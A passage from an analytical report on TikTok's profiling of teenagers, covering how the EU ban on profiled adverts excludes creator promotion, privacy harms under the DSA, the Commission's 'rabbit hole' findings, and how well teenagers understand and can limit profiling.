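The results for creator promotion are based on many more videos, so sample size is less of a concern. But the results could arise without TikTok deciding to target anyone with advertising. The accounts watched, liked and bookmarked every matching video, including promotional ones. A feed that learns from this behaviour will fill up with beauty videos, many of which feature products.

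Comparing promotion with the other videos in the same feed would test whether TikTok matches promotion to a user's interests more closely than other content. If about 92% of the beauty minor's ordinary videos were also about beauty, the promotion would simply reflect the rest of her feed, whereas a share of only half would suggest closer matching. This comparison isn't possible because the published counts give topics for the adverts but not for the other videos. In the audit by Pecher and colleagues, which used a similar routine, videos matching the user's interests rose to about 70% of the feed, so ordinary recommendation could account for much of the match between promotion and interests.

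The adult accounts also suggest that most of the gap between the two kinds of advertising comes from how TikTok distributes them, not from its treatment of minors. The ban doesn't protect adults, yet their accounts had effects of 60 to 87 points for creator promotion and only 10 to 16 points for formal adverts. The "five to eight times" figure compares minors' creator promotion with adults' formal adverts, so it reflects differences in both age and type of advertising. For creator promotion alone, the minors' effects were 6 to 26 points larger than the adults', but there was only one account for each combination of age and interest, so it isn't clear whether age was the reason.

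TikTok profiled the accounts under either explanation, because it used each account's behaviour to predict its interests and chose promotional videos to match. Whether TikTok intended those videos as advertising makes little difference to the viewer.

Some of the videos may not have been advertising. The AI model's instructions listed visible product names and prices among the signs of an undisclosed advert, so a girl reviewing a lipstick she had bought herself might count. When the researchers checked the model's labels by hand, its accuracy was as high as 90%, but they too could judge only by what was visible, without seeing the creators' contracts or bank accounts.

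The effects could also differ for a real teenager. The accounts were new and had one interest each, while most teenagers have several. The accounts also liked and bookmarked far more than most people do, so the audit can't show how strongly promotion would follow the interests of someone who only watches.

### Why the EU's ban doesn't cover creators

Article 28(2) of the DSA bars platforms from showing adverts based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Article 3(r) defines an advert as information that a platform presents "against remuneration specifically for promoting that information". Solarova and colleagues explain that, under this definition, the platform itself must receive the payment.

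Suppose a cosmetics company pays a creator €500 to praise a lipstick in a video. TikTok isn't paid to show the video, so it isn't an advert under the DSA, and TikTok is allowed to recommend it to a 16-year-old because she watches make-up lessons. If the company then pays TikTok to show the same video to more people, using a product called Spark Ads that turns existing posts into adverts, those paid showings count as adverts. The girl could still see them, but TikTok isn't allowed to use her profile to choose them.

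Some legal scholars argue that a platform isn't profiling when it uses information the user volunteered. Solarova and colleagues disagree, because the EU's GDPR defines profiling by what a company does with personal data, not by how it got the data. This dispute matters less for a feed based mainly on watch time, which users don't deliberately volunteer.

The DSA also requires platforms to give creators a way to declare commercial content. TikTok has a switch that adds the label "Paid partnership" or "Promotional content". But the DSA does not directly require the platform to correct a missing label. Only 14 of the 237 pieces of creator promotion in the minors' feeds (6%) had a label.

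Before the audit, the researchers looked at about 50 videos by 15 influencers popular with minors. Some creators with hundreds of thousands of followers mentioned a partnership only in a hashtag or gave a discount code, and others chose the wrong label. TikTok says it looks for signs such as discount codes and brand tags, but the researchers found that it had taken no visible action on some videos that mentioned brand partnerships. According to an EU-wide check they cite, only 20% of influencers consistently disclose commercial content.

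### Can teenagers recognise it?

According to the research that Solarova and colleagues review, minors can recognise that advertising is trying to sell products, but they often don't recognise that it is also meant to change their attitudes, and this limitation continues through adolescence. Their abstract goes further and describes adolescents as "unable to recognize or resist commercial persuasion", but the research they cite supports only the weaker claim that they often have difficulty doing so.

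Viewers can come to feel that they know a creator personally, which psychologists call a para-social relationship. A disclosure can alert minors to advertising, but it doesn't make those with a strong para-social relationship more critical of the advert. Solarova and colleagues take this finding from 2020 work by Boerman and Van Reijmersdal on children and YouTube, so it may not apply equally to 16-year-olds on TikTok.

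TikTok has also encouraged companies to make adverts that look like ordinary posts, through a campaign called "Don't Make Ads. Make TikToks", which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners cite. When the regulators tried the app, they found that advert labels were small and sometimes hard to notice, and that some adverts had no label. Teenagers watching for fun are likely to miss some adverts too, since even investigators looking for them had trouble. But neither the regulators nor Solarova and colleagues tested whether teenagers could pick out the promotion in a TikTok feed.

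### Should the ban cover creator promotion?

Solarova and colleagues want the EU to define advertising by its commercial purpose instead of by who gets paid, and to extend the ban on profiling minors to everything that definition covers. Older EU laws already take this approach, such as a 2006 directive on misleading advertising that covers any representation made in the course of business to promote goods or services. The main argument for widening the ban is that creator promotion can influence a teenager in the same way as a formal advert, and it made up 237 of the 265 adverts that the minors saw.

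EU consumer law already bans direct appeals to children to buy, and it bans hidden advertising no matter who receives the payment. Better enforcement of these rules would address deception, but it wouldn't stop a platform from using a girl's viewing history to choose properly labelled beauty promotions for her.

A wider ban would be harder to enforce than the present one. TikTok has a record of the formal adverts it has sold, but often not of deals between brands and creators. It would need software to find such promotion, and the software would make mistakes. If one video in ten were promotion, even a detector that was right 90% of the time would flag as many ordinary videos as promotional ones, as in the addiction example. Solarova and colleagues point out that their model used only publicly visible information, and that a platform should be able to do better.

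TikTok chooses videos in the For You feed based on the user's profile, so it would also have to remove these promotional videos from minors' feeds or select them in another way. Either change could reduce the audience of a large brand, a small business or a teenager selling her own jewellery.

A ban that applied only to labelled promotion could make disclosure even rarer, since creators who labelled their promotions would lose young viewers. The researchers' proposal to make platforms find unlabelled promotion therefore matters as much as the new definition. TikTok would have to add the missing label, warn the creator, and remove content after repeated failures. The evidence for this duty is stronger than the evidence for a wider ban on profiling, because missing labels are a problem whether TikTok targets promotion at minors or merely recommends it like any other video.

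## What harms to adolescents' privacy follow, and how strong is the evidence?

A 15-year-old whose feed fills with beauty promotion may enjoy it, skip it or buy something she regrets. Only some of the harms she could suffer are privacy harms, and scholars disagree about which ones.

In *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that a transfer of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which it takes place. Her theory, contextual integrity, describes each transfer by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. If a girl shows a rash to the school nurse, the nurse can tell a dermatologist without violating her privacy, but telling a cosmetics company would violate it, even if the girl never found out.

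This theory identifies privacy violations but doesn't measure the harm they cause. *Privacy Harms* (2022), by the law professors Danielle Keats Citron and Daniel Solove, sorts privacy harms into physical, economic, reputational and psychological harm, discrimination, damage to relationships and loss of autonomy. Loss of autonomy includes manipulation, loss of control over one's data, and "chilling effects", in which people avoid something lawful because someone may be watching. Much of the privacy harm that a short-video feed could do to a teenager is of this kind. It is hard to prove, since people may not notice that a company has steered them.

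Sceptics reply that losing control of data does little harm if nothing comes of it. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about a credit bureau that wrongly flagged people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The court let 1,853 people sue for damages over the false alerts because the bureau had sent their reports to other businesses, but it excluded the other 6,332, whose alerts had stayed in the bureau's files. By that reasoning, a profile that never leaves TikTok might harm nobody, but TikTok uses its profiles to choose what people see, whereas the bureau did nothing with the unsent alerts.

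### Separating privacy from content

A video can also hurt a viewer without any use of her data. A clip encouraging self-harm would be dangerous even if the platform showed everyone the same videos, because the harm comes from its content. One clip about feeling lonely may do a girl no damage, but 50 in an evening might. If she gets 50 because the platform recorded that she lingered on the first few, her personal data is part of the cause.

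The table separates what companies do from the harm that may result, because the evidence for what companies do is usually much stronger. "Documented" means that tests, a completed investigation or the company's own admission support the claim. "Alleged" means that a regulator, litigant or witness has made a claim that is still disputed. "Plausible" means that the harm could follow from how the system works, but the evidence doesn't show that it has happened to teenagers.

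| Harm | Evidence for the practice | Evidence of injury to teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Collection without valid permission | Documented | Loss of control documented; further injury plausible |
| Exposure of sensitive traits | Documented for some websites that send data to TikTok | Plausible |
| Exposure to strangers | Documented | Plausible |
| Use of a vulnerability to hold attention | Documented that viewing brings more of the same; alleged that safeguards fail | Alleged |
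| Use of a vulnerability to sell | Alleged | Plausible |
| Less room to change while growing up | Long histories documented on Douyin | Plausible |
| Leaks, foreign access and long retention | Staff misuse and storage in China documented | Plausible |

### Collection without valid permission

The Canadian regulators concluded in 2025 that TikTok had not obtained valid consent for tracking and profiling its users, including teenagers. They also concluded that it had no appropriate purpose for using underage children's data this way. TikTok disagreed with most of their findings, but by its own count it removes about half a million suspected underage accounts a year in Canada. It can collect data from each account before removing it.

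Citron and Solove consider the loss of control over personal data a harm in itself. It is less clear what other harm comes to a 12-year-old whose viewing TikTok has recorded for a year. TikTok may have used her records to train a model that now recommends videos to other people, but this probably has no effect on her that she could notice. The regulators established unlawful collection but did not trace a later injury to a particular child.

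### Exposure of sensitive traits

Contextual integrity is easy to apply when information leaves a medical or counselling website. Someone who asks a crisis line for help expects only the charity to know, so the transfers to TikTok that Disconnect and The Markup found broke the norms of the setting. Their tests showed where the data went, but didn't identify a teenager who suffered because of it.

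A trait that the platform infers from viewing could reach other people in more ordinary ways. A parent or classmate who glances at a girl's phone sees videos that the platform chose based on her viewing history. If she has watched many clips about coming out, the next one could reveal something she has told nobody. Advertisers can also learn about the people who click their adverts. If a company had targeted "#transgendergirl", one of the hashtags that the Canadian investigators found in TikTok's advertising portal, it would have known that TikTok linked everyone who reached its website through the advert to that hashtag.

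Such exposure could be dangerous for a gay or transgender teenager with a hostile family. A wrong inference could cause the same harm, since a suspicious parent may believe it. None of the audits or investigations described so far found a teenager whom the feed had exposed in this way, but they weren't designed to look for such cases, and a family in which it happened would have little reason to tell a regulator.

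### Exposure to strangers

On 24 July 2026, the European Commission sent TikTok preliminary findings on the settings of minors' accounts. Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, summarises them in *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026). Minors can choose a public account, which may let anyone see their videos, including people without a TikTok account. TikTok can also recommend videos from 16- and 17-year-olds' public accounts to any user through the For You feed.

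Strangers can still find a private account through other users' "following" and "followers" lists, and anyone can see its profile photo. Teenagers who never post are also exposed in these ways if they have a profile photo or follow someone.

The Commission considers that these settings expose minors to unwanted contact, cyberbullying and predatory behaviour. It also warns that a video may stay online and follow its creator into adulthood. It wants a minor's videos to be visible by default only to TikTok users the minor has accepted. Older minors could choose a wider audience within TikTok, but not outside it. TikTok would also stop recommending any minor's videos in the For You feed.

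TikTok said it would review the findings and "continue to engage constructively with the Commission", according to KSL's *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*, an Associated Press report. The company called protecting minors a shared goal and pointed to its record of improvement. In the same report, a Commission spokesperson says that anyone on the internet can see the private accounts of 16- and 17-year-olds. That goes further than the Maltese summary, which mentions only the profile photo and how easy the account is to find. The summary is probably the better guide to what strangers can see because it is more specific.

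Anyone can open the app and check the settings, but it is harder to establish how much harm they cause. Neither account of the findings includes an estimate of how many minors strangers have contacted through a public video or a follower list, or how many fewer there would be with stricter settings. The Commission's remedy would also make it harder for a 17-year-old musician to reach an audience, since most new viewers come through the For You feed.

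Contextual integrity helps explain why a video can violate privacy even though its creator chose to publish it. A joke made for 30 classmates is in a different context when 30,000 strangers see it. The creator may have known that her account was public without expecting the platform to show the joke to so many people.

### Use of a vulnerability to hold attention

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission issued its third set of preliminary findings against TikTok that year, after those on addictive design in February and minors' accounts in July. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending videos on a subject because the user has interacted with it before. The Commission considers this potentially harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

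*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that EU investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and followed TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos, in which people show their meals. Officials argued that one such video could look harmless, but that seeing many of them could do harm.

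That choice makes the case more relevant to privacy than an investigation of banned videos. If each clip is acceptable, any harm must come from the sequence, which the platform builds from a record of what the user watched. However, the Commission is enforcing rules on risks to users' wellbeing, and hasn't found that TikTok's use of the viewing record itself breached their privacy.

The Commission also judged TikTok's safeguards ineffective. TikTok uses "dispersion" to break up runs of similar videos, but the Commission found that this didn't reduce repetition enough. According to Martin, the Commission also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

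The Commission believes TikTok gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something (The Brussels Times, *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks*, 2026). For example, a girl might tap "not interested" on a diet video and then linger on the next one because it upsets her. A system that puts viewing time first would then show her more diet videos. The Commission therefore wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to recommend videos and to rely more on explicit preferences. It also asks for controls that are easier to find and use, and for regular tests of the algorithm.

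TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort how the platform works, according to Reuters' *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). The company also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The Commission's findings aren't final, and TikTok can examine the evidence and respond.

The audit by Kaplan and colleagues supports part of the Commission's case, because watching videos on a subject brought more of them. The "not interested" results look better for TikTok, since the button reduced cooking videos far more than skipping them did. But the researchers tested the button over a short period and on a subject that few people struggle to resist. Its effect could fade later, as the Commission believes.

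Outsiders can't yet check the Commission's tests. Officials keep the methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. The public accounts also don't break down the 20,000 videos by user or test account, so the sample could cover a few feeds thoroughly or many briefly. The average donor in the study by Masood and colleagues would see that many videos in about 60 days.

### TikTok's own assessment of the risk

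In its 2025 risk assessment for the EU, TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may affect their wellbeing even when each video follows the rules. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the company reached its risk ratings. TikTok rated these risks together with extended use and social comparison, in a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", as "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them.

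TikTok justified the lower rating by citing its removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion deals with videos that TikTok permits, so the removals are no evidence that dispersion works. A direct test would compare how often the feed shows a fifth video on the same theme with and without dispersion. TikTok also doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates, saying only that it adjusts its tolerance based on the latest information.

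### The safety change that TikTok withheld

In 2021, TikTok began to test a new safety feature of this kind by withholding it from 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, to find out whether the feature reduced the time people spent on the platform. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) describes the test, which Bloomberg had revealed in August 2026. The source was a sealed document, according to *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026).

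The feature changed the algorithm to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group that didn't get these changes included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that TikTok later reviewed his account. Of the more than 7,500 videos he had viewed in two weeks, 73% had themes of sadness or personal struggles and 10% broke TikTok's rules on suicide and self-harm content. The reviewers wrote that the company's prevention measures had not taken effect for him "by design".

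Videos that break the rules are a failure of moderation, whoever sees them. The long run of sad videos is closer to a privacy harm, because the feed can produce it only by using a record of what someone watches. The review shows that TikTok can sort one person's viewing history by emotional theme. The company could therefore have noticed what was happening, although it isn't clear that anyone there looked before his death.

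The case can't show that the feed caused the death. A person already in distress may look for sad videos and watch them longer, and the feed will then supply more. Distress and sad viewing would therefore go together even if the videos had no effect. Each may also make the other worse. One user in ten was in the group without the feature, so one death there doesn't show that its members were at greater risk.

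The experiment itself could provide better evidence. If TikTok assigned users to the groups at random, as companies usually do in such tests, the two groups would have been alike at the start, and a later difference in how often they saw repeated sad videos would be due to the feature. A survey of both groups could also have tested the feature's effect on their mood. The published reports describe time on the platform as the outcome of interest and don't give results for wellbeing.

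TikTok confirmed in a court filing that its tests may leave some users with "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. It said in a statement that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to learn how they work in practice. Using a comparison group is a standard way to find out whether a safety measure works, and withholding an unproven measure for a short time can be reasonable. The test is harder to defend if TikTok already expected the feature to protect people and mainly wanted to know how much viewing it would lose. Two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, accused TikTok of this in a letter to the company in August 2026.

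New York's attorney general, who is suing TikTok, has since added the test to the lawsuit. The state also alleges that thousands of users who turned on safety tools, including teenagers and children, received versions that didn't work. According to *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026), one of the tools was "Algo Refresh", which resets recommendations. If the allegation is true, this is a clearer harm to privacy than the withheld feature, because TikTok let these users believe it had stopped relying on their past behaviour, as they had asked, when it had not.

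### Use of a vulnerability to sell

The evidence that platforms sell products to teenagers when they feel low is weaker. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company could tell when a girl aged 13 to 17 deleted a selfie, and that advertisers could offer her a beauty product at that moment. Meta said her testimony was full of false claims.

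TikTok's systems could have a similar effect without anyone planning it. An auction that favours the advert a person is most likely to click may show girls who worry about their skin more skin-care adverts because they click on them more. The German audit found that promotion by creators closely followed the interests of minors' accounts. But these accounts were automated and had interests such as beauty and gaming, not insecurities, so the audit provides no evidence about distress.

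### Less room to change while growing up

Teenagers try out interests, friends and beliefs, and drop many of them. A recommender that uses old viewing data could make this harder. Douyin's, for example, can draw on more than a year of viewing. A girl who watched dieting videos at 14 might still get them at 15, after she had stopped wanting to lose weight.

Some evidence suggests that feeds adapt faster than this. Douyin's system responds quickly to recent viewing, and in the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, skipping cooking videos roughly halved their share of the feed. But the Commission found that a refreshed feed soon returns to its old pattern, which suggests that some interests are harder to remove from a feed. Researchers would need to follow real teenagers for a year or more to find out how often an abandoned interest reappears.

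A teenager may also hold back because she knows the app records what she watches. If she is curious about another religion but doesn't want it to appear in her feed, she may swipe past a video she would have liked to watch. This is a chilling effect in Citron and Solove's sense. Sock-puppet audits can't detect it because their automated accounts don't reproduce a teenager's embarrassment.

### Leaks, foreign access and long retention

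ByteDance admitted in December 2022 that employees had obtained data from journalists' TikTok accounts, including IP addresses, while trying to find out which colleagues had been talking to the press. The company dismissed the people involved. The victims were adults, but the case shows that staff could misuse account data despite the company's internal rules.

In 2025, TikTok told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it had found a limited amount of European users' data on servers in China, after saying during the regulator's inquiry that it stored none there. TikTok said that it had deleted the data and that the Chinese authorities had never asked it for European users' data. The regulator was concerned that Chinese law could give the authorities access, but it didn't report that they had used the data against anyone.

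The longer a company keeps a viewing history, the more a leak or misuse can reveal. The files that adults donated to Masood and colleagues averaged roughly four months of viewing. A teenager's history could show signs of a break-up, an illness and a change of political views. It would describe her less accurately as she grew up, but some of it could still be used to embarrass or blackmail her many years later.

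### Does adolescence make the same practice worse?

There are good reasons to think adolescents are more vulnerable than adults to privacy harms. They are still developing self-control, they care a great deal about what their peers think, and they have more years ahead in which old data could cause trouble. Developmental research supports the first point fairly well. *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle et al., 2019) tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. On average, reasoning and memory reached adult levels at about 16, while impulse control and resistance to peer pressure continued to develop beyond 18.

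A 16-year-old may understand an explanation of the feed as well as an adult does but find it harder to stop watching. If so, a system that treats every extra second of viewing as a preference would be wrong about what teenagers want to watch more often than about what adults want. This is an inference from general tests of self-control, which didn't involve short videos.

The evidence on wellbeing is less direct. *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben, Przybylski and colleagues, 2022) draws on British surveys that followed more than 17,000 people aged 10 to 21. Those who used social media more than usual for them tended to be less satisfied with life a year later, but only at ages 11 to 13 for girls, 14 to 15 for boys, and 19 for both. A fall in life satisfaction also predicted more social media use a year later, so the influence may run in both directions. The links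 were small, and the surveys asked people to estimate their time on social media in general, without measuring what any platform did with their data.

To show that profiling itself harms adolescents more than adults, researchers would need to give both groups a personalised and a non-personalised feed and compare the effects. Without such an experiment, the case for treating teenagers differently depends on their general development and on how long a record could affect them. These reasons may justify caution, but they don't establish how much more harm teenagers suffer.

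Teenagers also differ in how vulnerable they are. A confident 17-year-old may be less vulnerable than a lonely adult, which is why the Commission includes vulnerable adults in its November findings.

### What teenagers gain from the same data

Age data has the clearest benefit. TikTok can keep mature videos and most advertising away from a 14-year-old only if it has an estimate of her age. In the German audit, the minors' accounts saw far fewer formal adverts than the adults' overall, although one of the three pairs of accounts didn't follow the pattern. This protection requires the user's age but not a full viewing history.

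Recommendations based on viewing history can help a teenager find people like herself. Someone with a rare illness may know nobody else who has it, and she may not know which words to search for. If she lingers on one video about her symptoms, the feed can show her others without her telling her classmates. A list of popular videos would be much less likely to include them. The same inference could also expose her to a parent looking over her shoulder.

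Teenagers report benefits of this kind. In the Pew Research Center's *Connection, Creativity and Drama* (2022), a survey of 1,316 Americans aged 13 to 17, 80% said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 67% said it made them feel they had people who could support them through tough times. These answers cover social media as a whole, and a feed of friends' posts could provide much of the connection without profiling. They also have the same weakness as much of the evidence on harm, because teenagers who already have supportive friends may be more likely to answer positively.

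Safety filtering also uses viewing data. To avoid showing five videos about loneliness in a row, the software needs a record of the topics of the last four. That record is much smaller than the year or more of history that a recommender such as Douyin's can use.

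## Do teenagers understand the profiling, and can they limit it?

Most teenagers know that what they watch affects what they see next, but they know much less about what the platform records, what it infers from those records and how long it keeps them.

### What do they know?

*Children's Data Lives* (2025), a report from the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is based on interviews with British children aged 8 to 17. Most could explain why a video had appeared in their feed, and older children were generally clearer about it. Jamie, aged 16, described watch time quite accurately: if someone watches all of a three-minute video, TikTok takes this as a sign of interest and uses it to keep them in the app longer.

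But the children rarely thought of companies when they thought about sharing information. They talked about friends, strangers, school and doctors instead. Orla, also 16, listed Instagram photos, voice chat on the Xbox and a name on some accounts, all of which people share on purpose.

German researchers found a similar gap. For the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *“Suddenly, a Whole Hour Is Gone.” Young People on TikTok* (2025), they held six focus groups with 31 people aged 16 to 24, then interviewed 12 of them again using diagrams of their own TikTok data. Apart from likes and comments, the participants knew little about what TikTok collects and uses for its recommendations. One 16-year-old said she swiped past videos that didn't interest her and the algorithm then showed her fewer of them. The audit by Kaplan and colleagues suggests she was right. But a person can know that swiping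 changes their recommendations without thinking of each swipe as data that a company stores.

Kondo, Dunnell and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive visualizations for adolescents to understand and challenge algorithmic profiling*, describe a tool they built that turns a viewing history into a map, with similar videos close together and a slider for moving through time. In the summer of 2025, 27 participants aged 12 to 16 loaded their own histories, which contained between 100 and 60,000 videos, and explored them in sessions of about an hour. Most used YouTube data, and only five used TikTok data. Sixteen participants lived in Japan.

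The teenage participants knew that recommendations depended on what they had watched, but more than half had trouble explaining how this worked on short-video platforms. They had hardly thought about how long companies keep the data. A few guessed forever, and others a couple of years. One 14-year-old, whose tastes had changed, asked "what would be the point in it saving the data from last year". Douyin's engineers have found that old records do improve predictions. Some participants' histories went back to 2015, when they were four or five, though those early records can't have come from TikTok, which didn't exist yet.

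The map also helped participants imagine what could be inferred about them. One participant saw six months of TikTok use as a timeline of how they had been feeling, and was concerned that someone could learn so much from it. A 12-year-old was puzzled to find a cluster of piano videos, because they liked music but not the piano.

Participants were reacting to the researchers' map, which may differ from any profile a platform holds. The tool combined data from YouTube, Netflix and TikTok, and some participants came away worried that the three companies share viewing records, though the map couldn't show whether they do. Almost all said they had a better idea of how much data companies collect, but the researchers asked them in the same session, so it isn't clear how much they would remember a month later.

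### Do teenagers care about privacy?

Some evidence supports the common claim that teenagers don't worry about their privacy. The German participants were not very worried about data collection. In an older American survey, summarised in Pew Research Center's *Teens and social media*, only one teenager in five was very or extremely concerned about how much social media companies knew about them. But most of those surveyed felt they had little or no control over what the companies collected.

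Teenagers do guard information from other people. Bradley, 17, told the ICO's researchers that "your private life's your private life", by which he meant not telling random people about himself. Other children turned features off to regain control when a relationship changed. According to MLex's *Over half of children would bypass age checks* (2026), an ICO survey of more than 4,000 children and their parents found that 41% of the children had tried to get around parental monitoring tools. Some may have wanted privacy, but others may just have wanted more time on their phones.

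Teenagers may worry little about companies for several reasons. Some don't know what data companies collect. Others trust them, and the ICO (2024) reported that children generally trust "big companies". Many like the results. Most participants in the study by Kondo and colleagues found the power of the algorithms exciting or interesting, although many disliked the data collection behind it.

Others have given up, like the 12-year-old in that study who said "they do take lots of information about me, but I can't really control that". A 17-year-old from Norway, quoted in Amnesty International's *I Feel Exposed* (2023), called social media "very invasive". Amnesty received answers from 550 people aged 13 to 24 in 45 countries, but it distributed the questionnaire through its own and its partners' social media channels, so people who already worried about the subject may have been more likely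 to reply.

Surveys of how worried people are can't separate these causes. A better test would be to explain the profiling to teenagers, give them an easy way to switch it off without losing anything, and count how many use it. If few did, the claim that they don't care would be much stronger.

### What did TikTok tell young users?

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partner regulators examined whether TikTok had explained its profiling well enough for users' agreement to count as consent. They decided that users must actively agree (express consent), because the data could be sensitive when TikTok combined it and because users wouldn't expect TikTok to collect so much or use it in so many ways.

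When someone first opened TikTok, a pop-up linked to the terms and the privacy policy, and the user had to tap "Agree and Continue". The regulators found that this wasn't valid consent because TikTok hadn't told new users up front what kinds of data it collects, or that it uses the data to infer their interests and demographics, develop its algorithms, recommend videos and target adverts. The privacy policy listed the data and the uses at length but often didn't link them, so a reader couldn't work out which data TikTok used for which purpose.

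TikTok had published better explanations, but they were hard to find. Its Help Centre had a detailed article on how it recommends videos, and its Privacy Centre had another on adverts and personal data. The privacy policy didn't mention the Privacy Centre, and users couldn't easily get from the policy to the Help Centre article.

TikTok also had a youth portal, which it renamed the Teen Safety Center in 2024. The regulators found it by searching TikTok's website for the exact words "Youth Portal", but searches for "teen privacy" and "teen safety" didn't lead there. The only other route they found went through the Help Centre and a getting-started guide to a safety page, where the portal was one of 41 options. Teenagers who reached it could learn how to secure their accounts and limit who saw their videos, but it had no information about profiling, targeted adverts or how TikTok personalises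 the feed.

TikTok told the regulators that it had developed its youth material with youth groups and other outside partners. But the employees the regulators interviewed knew of no survey, focus group or other test of whether young users understood the material.

TikTok replied that it had written its privacy information for all ages and didn't want to overwhelm young people. Its youth material therefore concentrated on safety and contact with other users, while other documents covered its own practices. This reasoning is partly persuasive, because a message from a predator is a more urgent danger than an advertising profile. Revealing Reality's *Children's Data Lives*, the first round of the ICO's research, also found that parents were more concerned about their children's safety online than about data rights.

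The regulators agreed that safety was important but said TikTok also had to explain privacy in a way young people could understand. They had already found the other documents inadequate for adults. A safety portal could also have included a short explanation of profiling without overwhelming anyone.

The regulators concluded that TikTok had no evidence that young users understood the profiling, but they don't report testing whether those users did. The British and German interviews suggest that many wouldn't have understood it.

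Clearer wording may not be enough, however. The ICO found that children tended to ignore privacy information whether or not a company had made it accessible. They saw accepting the terms as one more step towards using an app. Erin, 15, sometimes couldn't be bothered with the settings and just clicked "accept all". The games company Supercell turned its privacy policy into a quiz that awards game coins for correct answers, but players have to open the policy to find the quiz. Teenagers in Canada could just as easily ignore the plain-language summary TikTok has since produced for them.

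### Who is a private account private from?

Social privacy (control over what other people can see) is easy to confuse with platform privacy (control over what data the company collects and how it uses that data). Most of TikTok's special settings for teenagers concern social privacy.

TikTok accounts are now private by default for everyone aged 13 to 17. The company made this change for 16- and 17-year-olds during the Canadian investigation. On a private account, only followers the teenager has approved can watch her videos. Users aged 13 to 15 also can't send or receive direct messages, and other people can't download their videos. These settings reduce teenagers' exposure to strangers, which is a concern of the European Commission.

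Making an account private does little to limit profiling. If the 15-year-old in the viewing log had made her account private before opening the feed, every entry would have been the same. TikTok would still have recorded that she watched the acne clip for 32 seconds, and could still have used this to choose the next video. She might reasonably think that a private account prevents this. None of the interview studies measured how many teenagers make this mistake.

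TikTok limits some of its own use of minors' data. It told the Canadian regulators that it doesn't collect young users' location through their phones' location services, and it restricts the data that advertisers can use to target them. It can still estimate their location from other data, such as an IP address. Blocking direct messages also leaves TikTok no messages to collect. The regulators acknowledged these limits but found that many of the default settings did little to restrict TikTok's own collection and use of data.

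### What do the controls change?

A teenager can also try to change the feed or the data behind it. The table shows what the main controls do.

| Control | What it changes | What data stays | Evidence from outside TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | Reduces similar videos | The viewing record, plus a record of the tap | It works in short tests, but the subject can return |
| Feed refresh | Resets recommendations | A reset isn't the same as deleting past records | The European Commission found only a brief effect |
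| Keyword filters and topic sliders | Block chosen words, or ask for more or less of a broad subject | Viewing records, plus the chosen settings | Kaplan and colleagues didn't test them |
| Advert settings | Limit some uses of data for choosing adverts | Data that TikTok has collected for other uses | The German audit tested TikTok's automatic rules for minors, not these settings |
| Data download | Gives the user a copy | Everything | Test accounts' files had nearly all the views, but most lacked likes and follows |
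| Account deletion | Stops new records under that account | Possibly some account records, and models already trained on the data | Outsiders can't easily check |

Most of these controls affect how TikTok uses data, and several give it more. For example, when a girl marks a diet video as "not interested", she gives TikTok more data about her. She can take back a like or unfollow an account, but Mosnar and colleagues describe watching as irreversible. Of the controls in the table, only deleting the account stops the app from recording her next view.

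The best evidence on "not interested" comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who also tested what happens when someone stops using the button. In each of the 15 runs that compared the button with skipping, two accounts continued as before for another 200 videos, one skipping and one using the button, while a matching account for each went back to watching the topic. The researchers counted a relapse if the account that went back received significantly more videos on the topic than its matching account.

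| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Total | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The button therefore seems to protect better than skipping, although 15 runs is a small sample. A relapse didn't necessarily mean the topic took over the feed again, since the definition required only a significant difference between the two accounts. It also may not be a fault, because someone who starts watching cooking videos again may want more of them. Relapse is a bigger problem for a viewer like the girl in the earlier example, who lingers on diet videos because they upset her.

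The accounts that used the button had just watched each video they marked, and the topic still became less common. This detail favours TikTok because it suggests that, in this test at least, pressing the button affected the feed more than watch time did, contrary to the Commission's view of the feed.

The button may also do less than users expect. In the earlier cooking test, it reduced the topic to 4.75% of the feed. For someone who sees 332 videos a day, the average in the study by Masood and colleagues, that is still about 16 cooking videos. Sixteen diet videos a day could be a lot for someone recovering from an eating disorder. Users also have to find the button, which appears only when they open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video.

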